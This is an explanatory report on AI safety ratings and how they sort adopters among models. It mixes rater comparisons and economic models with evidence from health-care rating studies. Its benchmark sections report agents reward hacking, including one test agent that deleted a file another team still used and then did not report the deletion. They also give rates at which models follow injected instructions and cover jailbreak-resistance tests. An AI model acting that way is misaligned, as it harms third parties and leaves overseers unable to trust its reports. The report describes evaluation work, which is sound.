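# How published AI safety ratings change who uses which AI models

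## What AI safety ratings exist and what they measure

An AI safety rating is a public score, grade, rank or label that shows how safe somebody judges an AI model, product or company to be. Universities, non-profit groups and testing companies publish these ratings. Microsoft keeps a safety leaderboard for its cloud customers, and US government evaluators have tested Chinese models and published the results. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes one of the best-known ratings, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is in its fourth edition. The first edition, issued in November 2024, graded six companies. Two more ratings appeared on 1 December 2026.

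Ratings of this kind are meant for adopters, the people and organisations that choose which AI model to use. An adopter can be a student picking a chatbot or a ministry buying for forty thousand staff. Some adopters are also deployers, who build a model into a product or service and so choose the model for all their customers.

An adopter can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes decent code. It is much harder to learn from ordinary use whether the model would help somebody plan an attack, because such failures are rare and have to be searched for. Developers usually do search for them, but seldom share the results in a form that can be compared across models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers rarely publish responsible-AI benchmark results for frontier models (the most capable ones on the market), and that transparency about large general-purpose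 models fell in 2025 after improving the year before. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, similarly complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers usually describe their safeguards by comparison with their own previous model. Buyers can learn from this that a product has improved, but not how it compares with a competitor's.

Better information would be enough if adopters bore all the consequences of their choice, but often other people bear them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The person who gave the order got the space, while the other team suffered external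 harm, which is harm to people other than the adopter who chose the model. An adopter who bears none of the harm has little reason to accept a slower or more expensive model, however clear the rating.

Adopters also differ in exposure, meaning how much harm would follow if their model failed or someone misused it. A hospital that gives a model access to prescriptions has far more exposure than someone who uses the same model to draft birthday verses.

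Publishing a rating does not change the model, but at first it can change which model people choose. Some adopters, the switchers, change models because of the rating, while others never see it or see it and stay where they are. The result is sorting, in which different kinds of adopters end up with differently rated products. If the switchers are mostly careful people with low exposure, the average score of the models in use can rise while total harm barely changes. This is an inference from how choice works, since the ratings described below measure developers and models, not who switched.

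### Companies, models and products

Raters assess company practices, model behaviour or finished products, and newspaper headlines tend to blur the differences between them. Company practices include whether a company tests for dangerous abilities before release, who can stop a launch, and how the company treats whistleblowers. Raters assess a model's behaviour with set tests, which measure, for example, the share of harmful requests it refuses. A finished product includes both the model and what the developer has built around it, such as filters on its inputs and outputs.

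Google has results on all three. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Google DeepMind third of nine companies for its practices. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst of the 20 models on a test of cheating by agents. When FAR.AI attacked four products with their safeguards switched on, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weaker ones. The two tests used different Gemini models, so their results do not contradict each other. Someone choosing a model who has read only that Google came third for safety knows little about the particular Gemini model on offer.

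### Grading the companies

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do when its models reach dangerous levels of ability. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Seven reviewers then graded each company in each domain: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each company's final score is the average of these grades on the American grade-point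 scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | F |
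| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F | F |

The reviewers graded against absolute standards, which is why even the top company received a C+. Anthropic came first in five of the six domains. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, though both companies received the same letter grade there. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.

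A threshold is a cut-off at which a grade, a rule or a buyer's decision changes. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because it scored 0.02 below 2.3, where a C+ begins on the American scale. It now has the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 lower. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index that scores models out of 100 on four dimensions drawn partly from European human-rights law, and gives a B from 65 upwards. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale scored exactly 65. A buyer who accepts only B-rated models would have to reject it if it scored one point lower.

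The index mainly measures company practices, but four of its 37 indicators are sets of model benchmarks, all in the current-harms domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C- in that domain and Meta gets a D-, though Meta scores well above both overall. The institute notes that Alibaba did better than expected on the benchmarks, but still gives the company a failing grade for risk assessment. An adopter who cares mostly about how a model responds to dangerous requests might do better to look at the current-harms grade than the overall one.

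Outsiders also cannot rebuild the score from the evidence, because reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The indicators include answering the institute's survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, though the endorsement is closer to a political position than to a safety measure. The five companies that returned the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places. Companies with good practices to report may be more likely to answer, or those that don't answer may lose marks on questions where there is little public information. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The institute adds that the ratings of Chinese companies without a published safety framework largely reflect the regulation they operate under.

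### Refusing the harmful, answering the harmless

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index rates models on one kind of behaviour. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models for buyers, launched it on 1 December 2026 with *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five evaluations, four public and one that the company wrote to test whether refusals hold when a user actively tries to get around them. The launch chart covers 56 models.

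A test that only counted refusals would give full marks to a model that refused everything. Over-refusal, a model's refusal of harmless requests, makes it less useful, and researchers have built tests for it. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* is one with 450 prompts: questions that merely sound dangerous sit next to look-alikes that really are, so that a model which reacts to alarming words gets caught out. Artificial Analysis takes the same idea into its score. It measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, R, and the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, C, and takes a mean of the two that leans towards R. In its simplest form a mean of this kind is

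score = w × R + (1 − w) × C, with w greater than one half.

If w is 0.6, for example, a model that refuses every request has R = 100% and C = 0%, so it scores 60. A model that answers every request scores 40. A model that handles each kind of request correctly 90% of the time scores 90, higher than either blanket policy.

A single number also hides differences that matter to particular buyers. With the same w, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 85, and so does a model that refuses 80% and answers 92.5%. A school might want the first and a security researcher the second, but they need R and C separately to tell the two apart.

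Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer has running. It tests open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run or alter, on local machines with no safety filter added, because the test is meant to imitate a motivated person, who could leave the filter out. This is a sensible way to measure what a model makes possible for somebody who means harm. It is less useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter, since the filtered product may be a good deal safer than the model as tested. The rating can also understate the risk, because a person with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the test covers only the weights as released.

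For now, Artificial Analysis covers harms that nearly everyone condemns: offensive hacking, self-harm, threats to child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. The launch article opens with recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing a goal, but a refusal test measures little of that behaviour. The company plans to cover malicious use of tools in a later version. It released the index alongside a list of business risks that it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia also makes models, so at least one of these partners has an interest in how raters measure the risks.

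### Averages of unlike things

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, based its risk index on a wider mix of behaviour. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes six tests, which cover willingness to answer biology questions that could serve good or bad ends, resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, overconfidence on difficult academic questions, lying under pressure, strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful actions in text adventure games. The centre averages the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro, which then led the centre's ability rankings, came ninth. Those models are now about a year old and newer ones have overtaken them, so the figures illustrate the method but are not a guide to choosing a model to buy today.

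A plain average gives overconfidence about exam questions the same weight as resistance to misuse. This may be reasonable, since an overconfident adviser also does harm, but a bank and a biology laboratory would probably want different weights. None of the six tests counts refusals of harmless requests, so over-refusal doesn't directly lower a model's score.

The same model can look very different under another set of tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested models on standard safety benchmarks in January 2026. On XSafeAI's project page for the report, Gemini 3 Pro has an average safe rate of 88.06%, second only to GPT-5.2 at 91.59%. The comparison covered only five models, so second place there is not strictly comparable to ninth place on the other index, but the two results would still give buyers quite different impressions of the model. Averages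 can also hide a bad result. Qwen3-VL scored just 45% on a test of social bias, while most of the models did well at refusing openly harmful instructions.

### Products under attack and agents at work

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published on 29 July 2026, rates AI products as people use them, with their safeguards in place. Its researchers estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools would have to spend to get past the safeguards of four leading models reliably. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the researchers tried, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. FAR.AI cautions that the researchers tried a representative set of attacks, and that withstanding them does not certify a model as safe. The leaderboard also covers only four models and does not measure bias, privacy or over-refusal.

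The article's subtitle is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", because an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. Even if a rating moves a thousand honest firms from the weakest product to the strongest, attackers can still use the weakest. Switching protects those firms, for instance against outsiders who would misuse their services, and does much less for the public. This argument is plausible but based on attackers' motives. FAR.AI has not measured how often they move from one model to another.

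For this reason, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the ranking. It lists attacks that any leading model should withstand, using defences that other developers already run. The standard is a proposed safety floor, a minimum that every product must meet whatever its rating. It is voluntary unless it is required by a gatekeeper, meaning a regulator, marketplace, insurer or other body whose decision on a score binds others. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI, which would make their purchasing offices gatekeepers.

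Gray Swan's tracker is the broadest of the model ratings. It launched on 1 December 2026, and TechCrunch reported on it the next day. The tracker lists 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of the training data for developers' next models. The company also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models, and it uses attacks from these competitions in its tests. It reports the results of each test separately, which avoids the problems of averaging. However, coverage is uneven. The misuse benchmarks include 54 models, while the cheating benchmark includes 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight.

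The benchmark that made the news measures cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the task properly. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and, according to Faisal, repeats every variant five times. The deleted file in the shared store comes from this test. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch story.

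Google's position reverses on the same tracker's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for an agent in material it reads while working, such as a web page. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of following such instructions across 15 different attacks. The open-weight models did far worse than the closed ones, with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, told TechCrunch that a firm planning to host an open-weight model for its own staff needs to know whether reasonable behaviour comes built in. Such a firm would have reason to hesitate after seeing these results. According to InternetUA, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, which is relevant because it works with Nvidia on new safety tests.

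### Why two raters can rank the same firms differently

The Future of Life Institute's index and Gray Swan's tracker rank Anthropic and OpenAI in opposite order. The index puts Anthropic ahead, 2.66 to 2.28. On Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, the four models with the lowest cheating rates are all from OpenAI, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each.

| Rating | What the rater assessed | Anthropic | OpenAI |
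|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall score (higher is better) | Company practices, evidence to 3 June 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 |
| Gray Swan, cheating rate (lower is better) | Behaviour of agents in 25 scenarios | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Both raters could be right, because most of the institute's indicators concern documents, commitments and internal rules, and a company can have better rules than its rival but an agent that takes shortcuts slightly more often. Timing also matters, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in June and OpenAI's model came out in November. The size of the gap also depends on the comparison, since a rate of four in a hundred is five times OpenAI's but tiny compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

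Which ranking an adopter should use depends on what it plans to do. A firm about to give agents access to shared files has good reason to check the cheating rate first. A government signing a ten-year contract may care more about whether the developer will still keep its promises after releasing three more models, and the institute's grades, though subjective, are more relevant to that. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach dangerous limits.

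Each of these scores applies only to the version the rater examined. A deployer who adds a filter, rewrites the system prompt or connects the model to a payment system has made a new, unrated product and changed its exposure to risk. A model's leaderboard score is also the same whether the model is used in a homework helper or to handle a hospital's drug orders.

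## How a score sorts adopters: a model with numbers

Economists have long studied markets in which the seller knows how good the product is and the buyer doesn't. Their theories help explain why the developer of a safer model may not prove that it is safer, and how buyers and prices may change once an outsider publishes the difference. The theories concern markets in general, so applying them to AI safety ratings is an inference. The figures for models A and B below are made up to show the arithmetic.

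### Why good sellers may stay silent

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can destroy a market. In one example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car has a price that would suit both. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the best remaining cars stop selling and the average quality falls again. At any price above zero, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody trades.

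AI models do sell, but a milder version of the problem may still apply. Akerlof argues that when buyers judge by average quality, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who paid for it. A developer that spends months making its model harder to misuse can't charge for the work if buyers don't see the result. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licences. Guarantees help less with external harm, because someone harmed by another person's use of a model usually has no contract with the developer.

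A seller with a good product could also disclose its quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes of apples who may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. Every seller with something in the box therefore does best by disclosing the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts from a buyer but can't misstate them. Economists call this unravelling, because the best seller discloses to stand out, then the second best has the same reason to, and so on down to the worst.

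If unravelling worked for AI safety, developers would already have published comparable results and raters would have little to add. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, and several look doubtful for AI safety.

- **Disclosure costs nothing.** Dranove and Jin cite models in which only sellers above a certain quality disclose once it costs something to do so. The cost has to be large enough, however. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible as long as no seller would pay more to disclose than it gains over being taken for the worst. Grossman adds that the lemons problem returns if buyers can't check the claims at a reasonable cost and sellers can't offer a warranty instead.
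- **Buyers will pay something for any improvement.** They may pay nothing for safety that protects only strangers.
- **Buyers treat silence as bad news.** Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. The players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback.

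Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. Suppose that two developers each run 20 safety tests, and each shows its best five results because a buyer has time to read only five from each. The two sets may look equally good even if one model did badly on its other 15 tests and the second model did nearly as well on its other 15 as on its best five. An outside rater who puts both models through the same tests removes this selection, even if the developers would not have volunteered the results.

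### Who chooses the safer model

Suppose that model A is safer than model B. An adopter chooses A if

v × g > Δp − Δu.

Here g is the safety gap as the adopter sees it, in percentage points of the harm rate, which is the expected harm in a year per unit of exposure. The adopter values each point at v dollars a year. Δp is the extra price of A and Δu is its extra usefulness, both in dollars a year. If A is less useful than B, for instance because it refuses too many requests, Δu is negative and A's safety advantage must be worth more to the adopter to make up the difference.

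Suppose A costs $300 more a year than B and is worth $100 more in everyday use, so its extra safety must be worth more than $200 to an adopter who chooses it. Before the rating comes out, adopters believe the safety gap is one percentage point, and only those who value a point at more than $200 choose A. The rating then shows that the gap is four points. This lowers the cut-off to $50 a point, so adopters who value a point at between $50 and $200 switch to A. A hospital that values a point at $500 was already using A, and a student who values it at $5 stays with B.

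The value v reflects the harm the adopter cares about, which may be much less than the total harm. Suppose a failure would do $100,000 of damage and the firm using the model would bear a tenth of it. Cutting the yearly chance of failure by one percentage point would save the firm $100 a year on average, and society as a whole $1,000. Before the rating, the firm would not have chosen A, but it would have if it had borne the full cost of a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same mismatch for developers, using the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear costs that are not included in the cost of developing the product.

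A rating can also drive careful adopters away from the safer model. Suppose a security team values each percentage point at $250 and therefore used A before publication. The team learns from the rating's over-refusal figures that A refuses much of its legitimate work, and now estimates that A is worth $800 a year less than B. The four-point gap is worth $1,000 to the team, but A's lower usefulness and higher price together cost it $1,100, so it moves to B. If a mistake by this team could do a lot of damage, its move to B may matter more than many students' moves to A.

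The rule so far ignores switching costs. If switching costs $400 in the first year and adopters consider only that year, only those who value a point at more than $150 will leave B, and the security team will stay with A. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers that switching costs in AI are substantial, because users keep paying several times the price of open-weight models. Users may instead be paying some of that premium for better performance, or for a supplier they can hold to account. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) provides some evidence for the rule's price and usefulness terms. It reports that the use of open and closed models in one marketplace changes with their relative prices and capabilities. Neither finding shows how much adopters will pay for safety.

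### What prices do next

Once adopters know that A is safer, its developer can charge more. In the example above, a price increase of $120 raises the cut-off from $50 to $80. An increase of $600 returns the cut-off to $200, its level before publication, so the rating changes what adopters pay but not which model they use.

Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, worked out the prices that two competing firms would set when buyers can see which product is better. The buyers in their model have the same tastes but different incomes. At any pair of prices, buyers at one income level are indifferent between the products. Richer buyers choose the better product, and poorer buyers choose the other. The rule for A and B similarly divides adopters by the value they place on safety.

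If the two products are equally good, the firms undercut each other until the price reaches zero, since the model leaves out production costs. If one is better, both firms can charge more than zero. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 1 to 3, the products have qualities of 4 and 5, and buying neither counts as a quality of 1. Shaked and Sutton's formulas then give prices of about 0.08 and 0.33, and five-sixths of buyers choose the better product. If the better product's quality rises to 6, the prices increase to about 0.17 and 0.56, but its share of buyers stays at five-sixths. Both firms earn more, including the one whose product hasn't changed.

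This suggests that the first rating to reveal a difference could change which model many adopters choose, while later news of a wider gap might mostly change prices. The AI market has more than two sellers, though, and adopters don't enjoy all the benefits of safety themselves. Disclosure can also have the opposite effect and lower prices. Dranove and Jin describe a 2008 model by Board in which two sellers withhold information even though disclosing it is free, because disclosure could make them compete harder on price. Price records from before and after a rating would show which effect was stronger, if no new AI model came out at the same time.

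Developers often charge by the amount of text a model processes, so when the price rises, an adopter with ten times the use pays ten times as much extra. If the heaviest users also have the most exposure, a higher price for A could shift a good deal of exposure to B.

Creane, Jeitschko and Sim examine a related effect in markets where only some products are certified. Certification moves good products to the buyers who value them most, which makes the market more efficient. But it also lowers the average quality of the uncertified products, which can drive some good producers out. This could happen to a small developer whose safe model no rater has tested. Another problem for AI is that the adopters who value safety most may not be the ones whose failures would do the most harm.

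### Adding up the harm

Assume for now that each model's harm rate is fixed and is the same for every adopter. An adopter's expected harm is then its exposure multiplied by the harm rate of its model. An adopter that moves from B to A reduces total harm by its exposure times the gap between the two rates. A move from A to B increases total harm in the same way, and adopters that stay put change nothing. Adding up all the moves gives

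change in total harm = (harm rate of B − harm rate of A) × (exposure of switchers to B − exposure of switchers to A).

Suppose there are 100 adopters. Eighty have an exposure of 1, such as people who draft letters, and twenty have an exposure of 10, such as clinics that let a model handle prescriptions. Half of each group uses A and half uses B, so each model has 40 low-exposure and 10 high-exposure adopters, whose exposures add up to 140. If the harm rate is 1% for A and 5% for B, expected harm is 140 × 0.01 + 140 × 0.05 = 8.4.

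After a rating comes out, 30 low-exposure adopters move from B to A. The formula gives a change of 0.04 × (0 − 30) = −1.2, so harm falls to 7.2. If five high-exposure adopters also move from A to B because of a price rise or over-refusal, the change from the starting point becomes 0.04 × (50 − 30) = +0.8, and harm rises to 9.2.

| What happens | Adopters using A | Average harm rate per adopter | Total expected harm |
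|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rating | 50 | 3.0% | 8.4 |
| 30 low-exposure adopters move to A | 80 | 1.8% | 7.2 |
| The same 30 move to A and 5 high-exposure adopters move to B | 75 | 2.0% | 9.2 |
| Only 5 high-exposure adopters move, all to A | 55 | 2.8% | 6.4 |

In the third case, 75 of the 100 adopters use the safer model and the average harm rate per adopter has fallen by a third, but total harm has risen. A rater who looked only at A's market share would conclude that the rating had worked. In the last case, A gains only five users, but harm falls more than when thirty low-exposure adopters move. Three high-exposure adopters moving to B would be enough to cancel the benefit of those thirty moves.

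The size of the gap affects how much total harm changes, but whether harm rises or falls depends only on which group of switchers has more exposure. This holds as long as A is the safer model for the harm in question. If the rating ranks the models in the wrong order, every switch to the higher-rated model adds harm.

Applying the formula requires knowing which adopters switched and how much exposure each had. Sales figures and counts of the text each model processes don't provide this. A novelist may run far more text through a model than a clinic's prescription checker does, with much less at stake.

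### When the harm depends on the user

The same model can be more dangerous in one adopter's hands than in another's, because adopters decide what a model may do and whether anyone checks its work. Grossman's analysis of warranties starts with buyers who can't affect the chance of a breakdown, which is a poor assumption for AI.

Suppose the high-exposure adopters in the example check the output of whichever model they use, so their harm rates are 1% with A and 1.5% with B. Total harm starts at 4.9. The 30 low-exposure switchers still reduce harm by 1.2, while the five high-exposure adopters that move to B add only 50 × 0.005 = 0.25. Total harm falls to 3.95, even though the same adopters switch as in the bad case above.

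A poor safety score makes a model more attractive to an attacker, so v is negative for this kind of adopter. Suppose one of the adopters with an exposure of 10 is an attacker, whose harm rate is 5% with A and 60% with B. If the attacker moves from A to B, harm rises by 5.5, more than four times what the 30 low-exposure switchers save. FAR.AI warns of this case when it says that attackers will go to the weakest model.

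Adopters may also trust a well-rated model with more work, which raises their exposure. An adopter that switches from B to A and doubles its exposure still causes less harm than before, because A's harm rate is a fifth of B's. It causes more harm only if its exposure grows more than fivefold.

To settle these cases, researchers would need the rate of harm for each kind of user with each model, including the effect of the user's own checks. A single rate per model is not enough. Researchers would also need records of what adopters allowed their models to do before and after switching. For attackers, the important facts are how many switch to another model when one refuses and how much more they achieve with it.

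### When makers improve their models

A poor rating may persuade B's developer to make the model safer. This benefits every adopter that stays with B, including those that never saw the rating. To include this effect, we can add to the formula the change in each model's harm rate times the total exposure of its users after the switching.

In the bad case above, where harm reached 9.2, B ends up with 10 low-exposure and 15 high-exposure adopters, with a combined exposure of 160. If B's developer cuts the harm rate from 5% to 4.5%, harm falls by 0.8, back to 8.4. A cut to 3% lowers it to 6.0. A modest improvement to the worse model can therefore outweigh a bad pattern of switching, especially if that model has kept the adopters with the most exposure.

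Whether the developer would make the improvement is less clear. In Shaked and Sutton's model, the maker of the worse of two products does not want to catch up completely, since identical products would wipe out its profit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that an AI developer may also hold back because it may not receive the full gain from its spending on safety. Or a developer might improve what the rater measures and neglect the rest. Dranove and Jin discuss models in which this leaves buyers worse off. If B's score improves while its harm rate stays at 5%, some adopters will go back to it and harm will rise.

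To tell whether B became safer or only scored better, researchers need to measure its harm rate with tests its developer could not prepare for, or with records of harm during use. They also need to estimate how much B would have improved without the rating, because developers release new versions anyway.

### When adopters give up AI

Some adopters may respond to a rating by using neither model. Dranove and Jin report a theory that disclosure can reduce demand for a whole industry. They use it to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. A rating that gave every AI model a poor grade could similarly reduce demand for all of them.

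When adopters stop using AI, the effect on total harm depends on what they do instead. If all ten high-exposure adopters that start with B drop it, the harm that AI causes falls by 100 × 0.05 = 5. But if they go back to doing the work by hand with a harm rate of 7%, their total harm rises from 5 to 7. If the harm rate by hand is 2%, their total harm falls to 2, and if they give up the task, it falls to zero. Similarly, newcomers whom a good rating persuades to try A reduce harm only if A does the job more safely than whatever they used before.

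Few adopters might leave. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found that in a laboratory market with hidden AI quality, partial disclosure changed which systems people used but not how often they used one. Adopters could also move to unrated models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off access to open-weight models pushes demand towards systems that are harder to see and govern. A rating would probably have a weaker effect, because it leaves every model on the market.

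The outcome depends on how often the replacement fails, whether it is an employee, older software or an unrated model. Records of AI incidents don't cover work done without AI, so they would show an improvement even if the adopters who left were now making more mistakes by hand.

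## Who reads a rating and acts on it: hospitals, nursing homes and health plans

To tell whether a rating reduces harm, researchers need to know who switched and how much each person had at stake. Few records show this for AI. Health care has better records because governments have published ratings of hospitals, nursing homes and insurance plans since the early 1990s. Hospital and insurance files show where patients went, how ill they were and often how poor they were.

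Most of the studies come from the United States and concern Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives nursing homes one to five stars. It also gives stars to Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that people can choose instead of the government's own insurance. Medicaid, a separate public programme for people on low incomes, pays for many long stays in nursing homes.

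A patient can act on a rating only if they see it, understand it, and have a better option that they can reach, afford and get into. Patients drop out at each step.

### Seeing the score

Many patients never look at nursing-home ratings. According to Medical Xpress (2018), a 2016 study found that lack of awareness and mistrust of the data held back use of Nursing Home Compare, the CMS website that publishes them. The professionals who help patients choose a home may not look at the ratings either. *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality* (Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2004 survey in which 28% of hospital discharge planners, who arrange care for patients leaving hospital, used the site in their work.

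In autumn 2012 CMS wrote to everyone whose Medicare Advantage plan had received fewer than three stars for three years in a row. They could already have looked up the rating themselves. The letter named their plan, explained the stars and suggested comparing the plan with others nearby. People whose plans had been rated low for fewer years in a row got no letter. *Encouraging Medicare Advantage Enrollees to Switch to Higher Quality Plans*, by Howell, Deb and colleagues, compared the two groups, each of about 150,000 people. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found that 28.0% of those who got the letter moved to a plan with at least three stars, compared with 15.3% of those who didn't.

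CMS did not choose the recipients at random, and their plans had already been losing 17.1% of members a year, compared with 12.4% for the comparison plans. Howell and colleagues adjusted for this too, but differences between the plans may still explain some of the gap. Even so, a gap of nearly 13 points is large for a letter whose contents were almost all on a public website already.

More than half of the recipients (57.3%) stayed in the same plan anyway. Some may have had good reasons, such as keeping their doctor or avoiding a higher premium. But *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?*, a review of research on drug-plan choice, describes a randomised study in which most people stayed even after a letter about how much they could save. The letter raised switching from 17% to 28%.

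Reminders don't affect everyone equally. In *Health Plan Switching and Health Care Utilization*, a randomised trial with 42,470 households, emails raised the share that changed health plan from 4.1% to 7.2%. The increase was 2.0 percentage points among households with incomes up to twice the federal poverty level and 4.7 points among those above four times that level. The poorer households had the larger proportional increase, but so few of them switched without an email that the gap in switching rates between the two groups still widened. The emails were not about quality ratings, so the trial is evidence about attention in general.

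### Understanding it

By 2008, Nursing Home Compare listed 19 clinical measures for each home, along with staffing levels and inspection results. Perraillon and colleagues describe two studies of the site from before it added star ratings. Grabowski and Town found no meaningful effect on homes' market shares, while Werner and colleagues found that patients moved slightly towards homes with better scores for short-term care.

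In December 2008 CMS added an overall star rating and left the detailed figures on the site. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky studied the change using 2.3 million admissions to 16,147 nursing homes between 2005 and 2010. They worked out how many stars each home would have had before the change and tested whether demand followed quality more closely once the stars were public. According to Penn LDI's *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (2016), one-star homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4%, while homes with two to four stars saw little change. These are relative changes, so a one-star home with 10% of local admissions would typically have dropped to 9.2%.

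All homes got their stars at the same time, so the study had no unrated homes for comparison. Perraillon and colleagues instead compared homes just above and just below a cut-off between two ratings. These homes have almost the same inspection record, so if those with the extra star then get more patients, the star is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The results for the first six months were as follows.

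| Extra star | Change in admissions, main sample | Change in homes less than 95% full |
|---|---|---|
| From one to two | −0.7% (not statistically significant) | −3.1% |
| From two to three | +3.6% | +7.1% |
| From three to four | +4.7% | +4.9% |
| From four to five | +2.1% | +4.5% |

In Skilled Nursing News' *Why Getting an Extra CMS Star Can Boost a SNF's Census* (2018), Perraillon says "the unqualified answer" is that a better rating benefits a home. But in the table, a second star brought no extra patients. Medical Xpress offers two explanations, that poorer patients don't have many options and that low-rated homes are already crowded. The study's figures don't support the crowding explanation. Only 17% of one-star homes were more than 95% full, compared with 31% of five-star homes, and a second star brought no gain even in homes with free beds.

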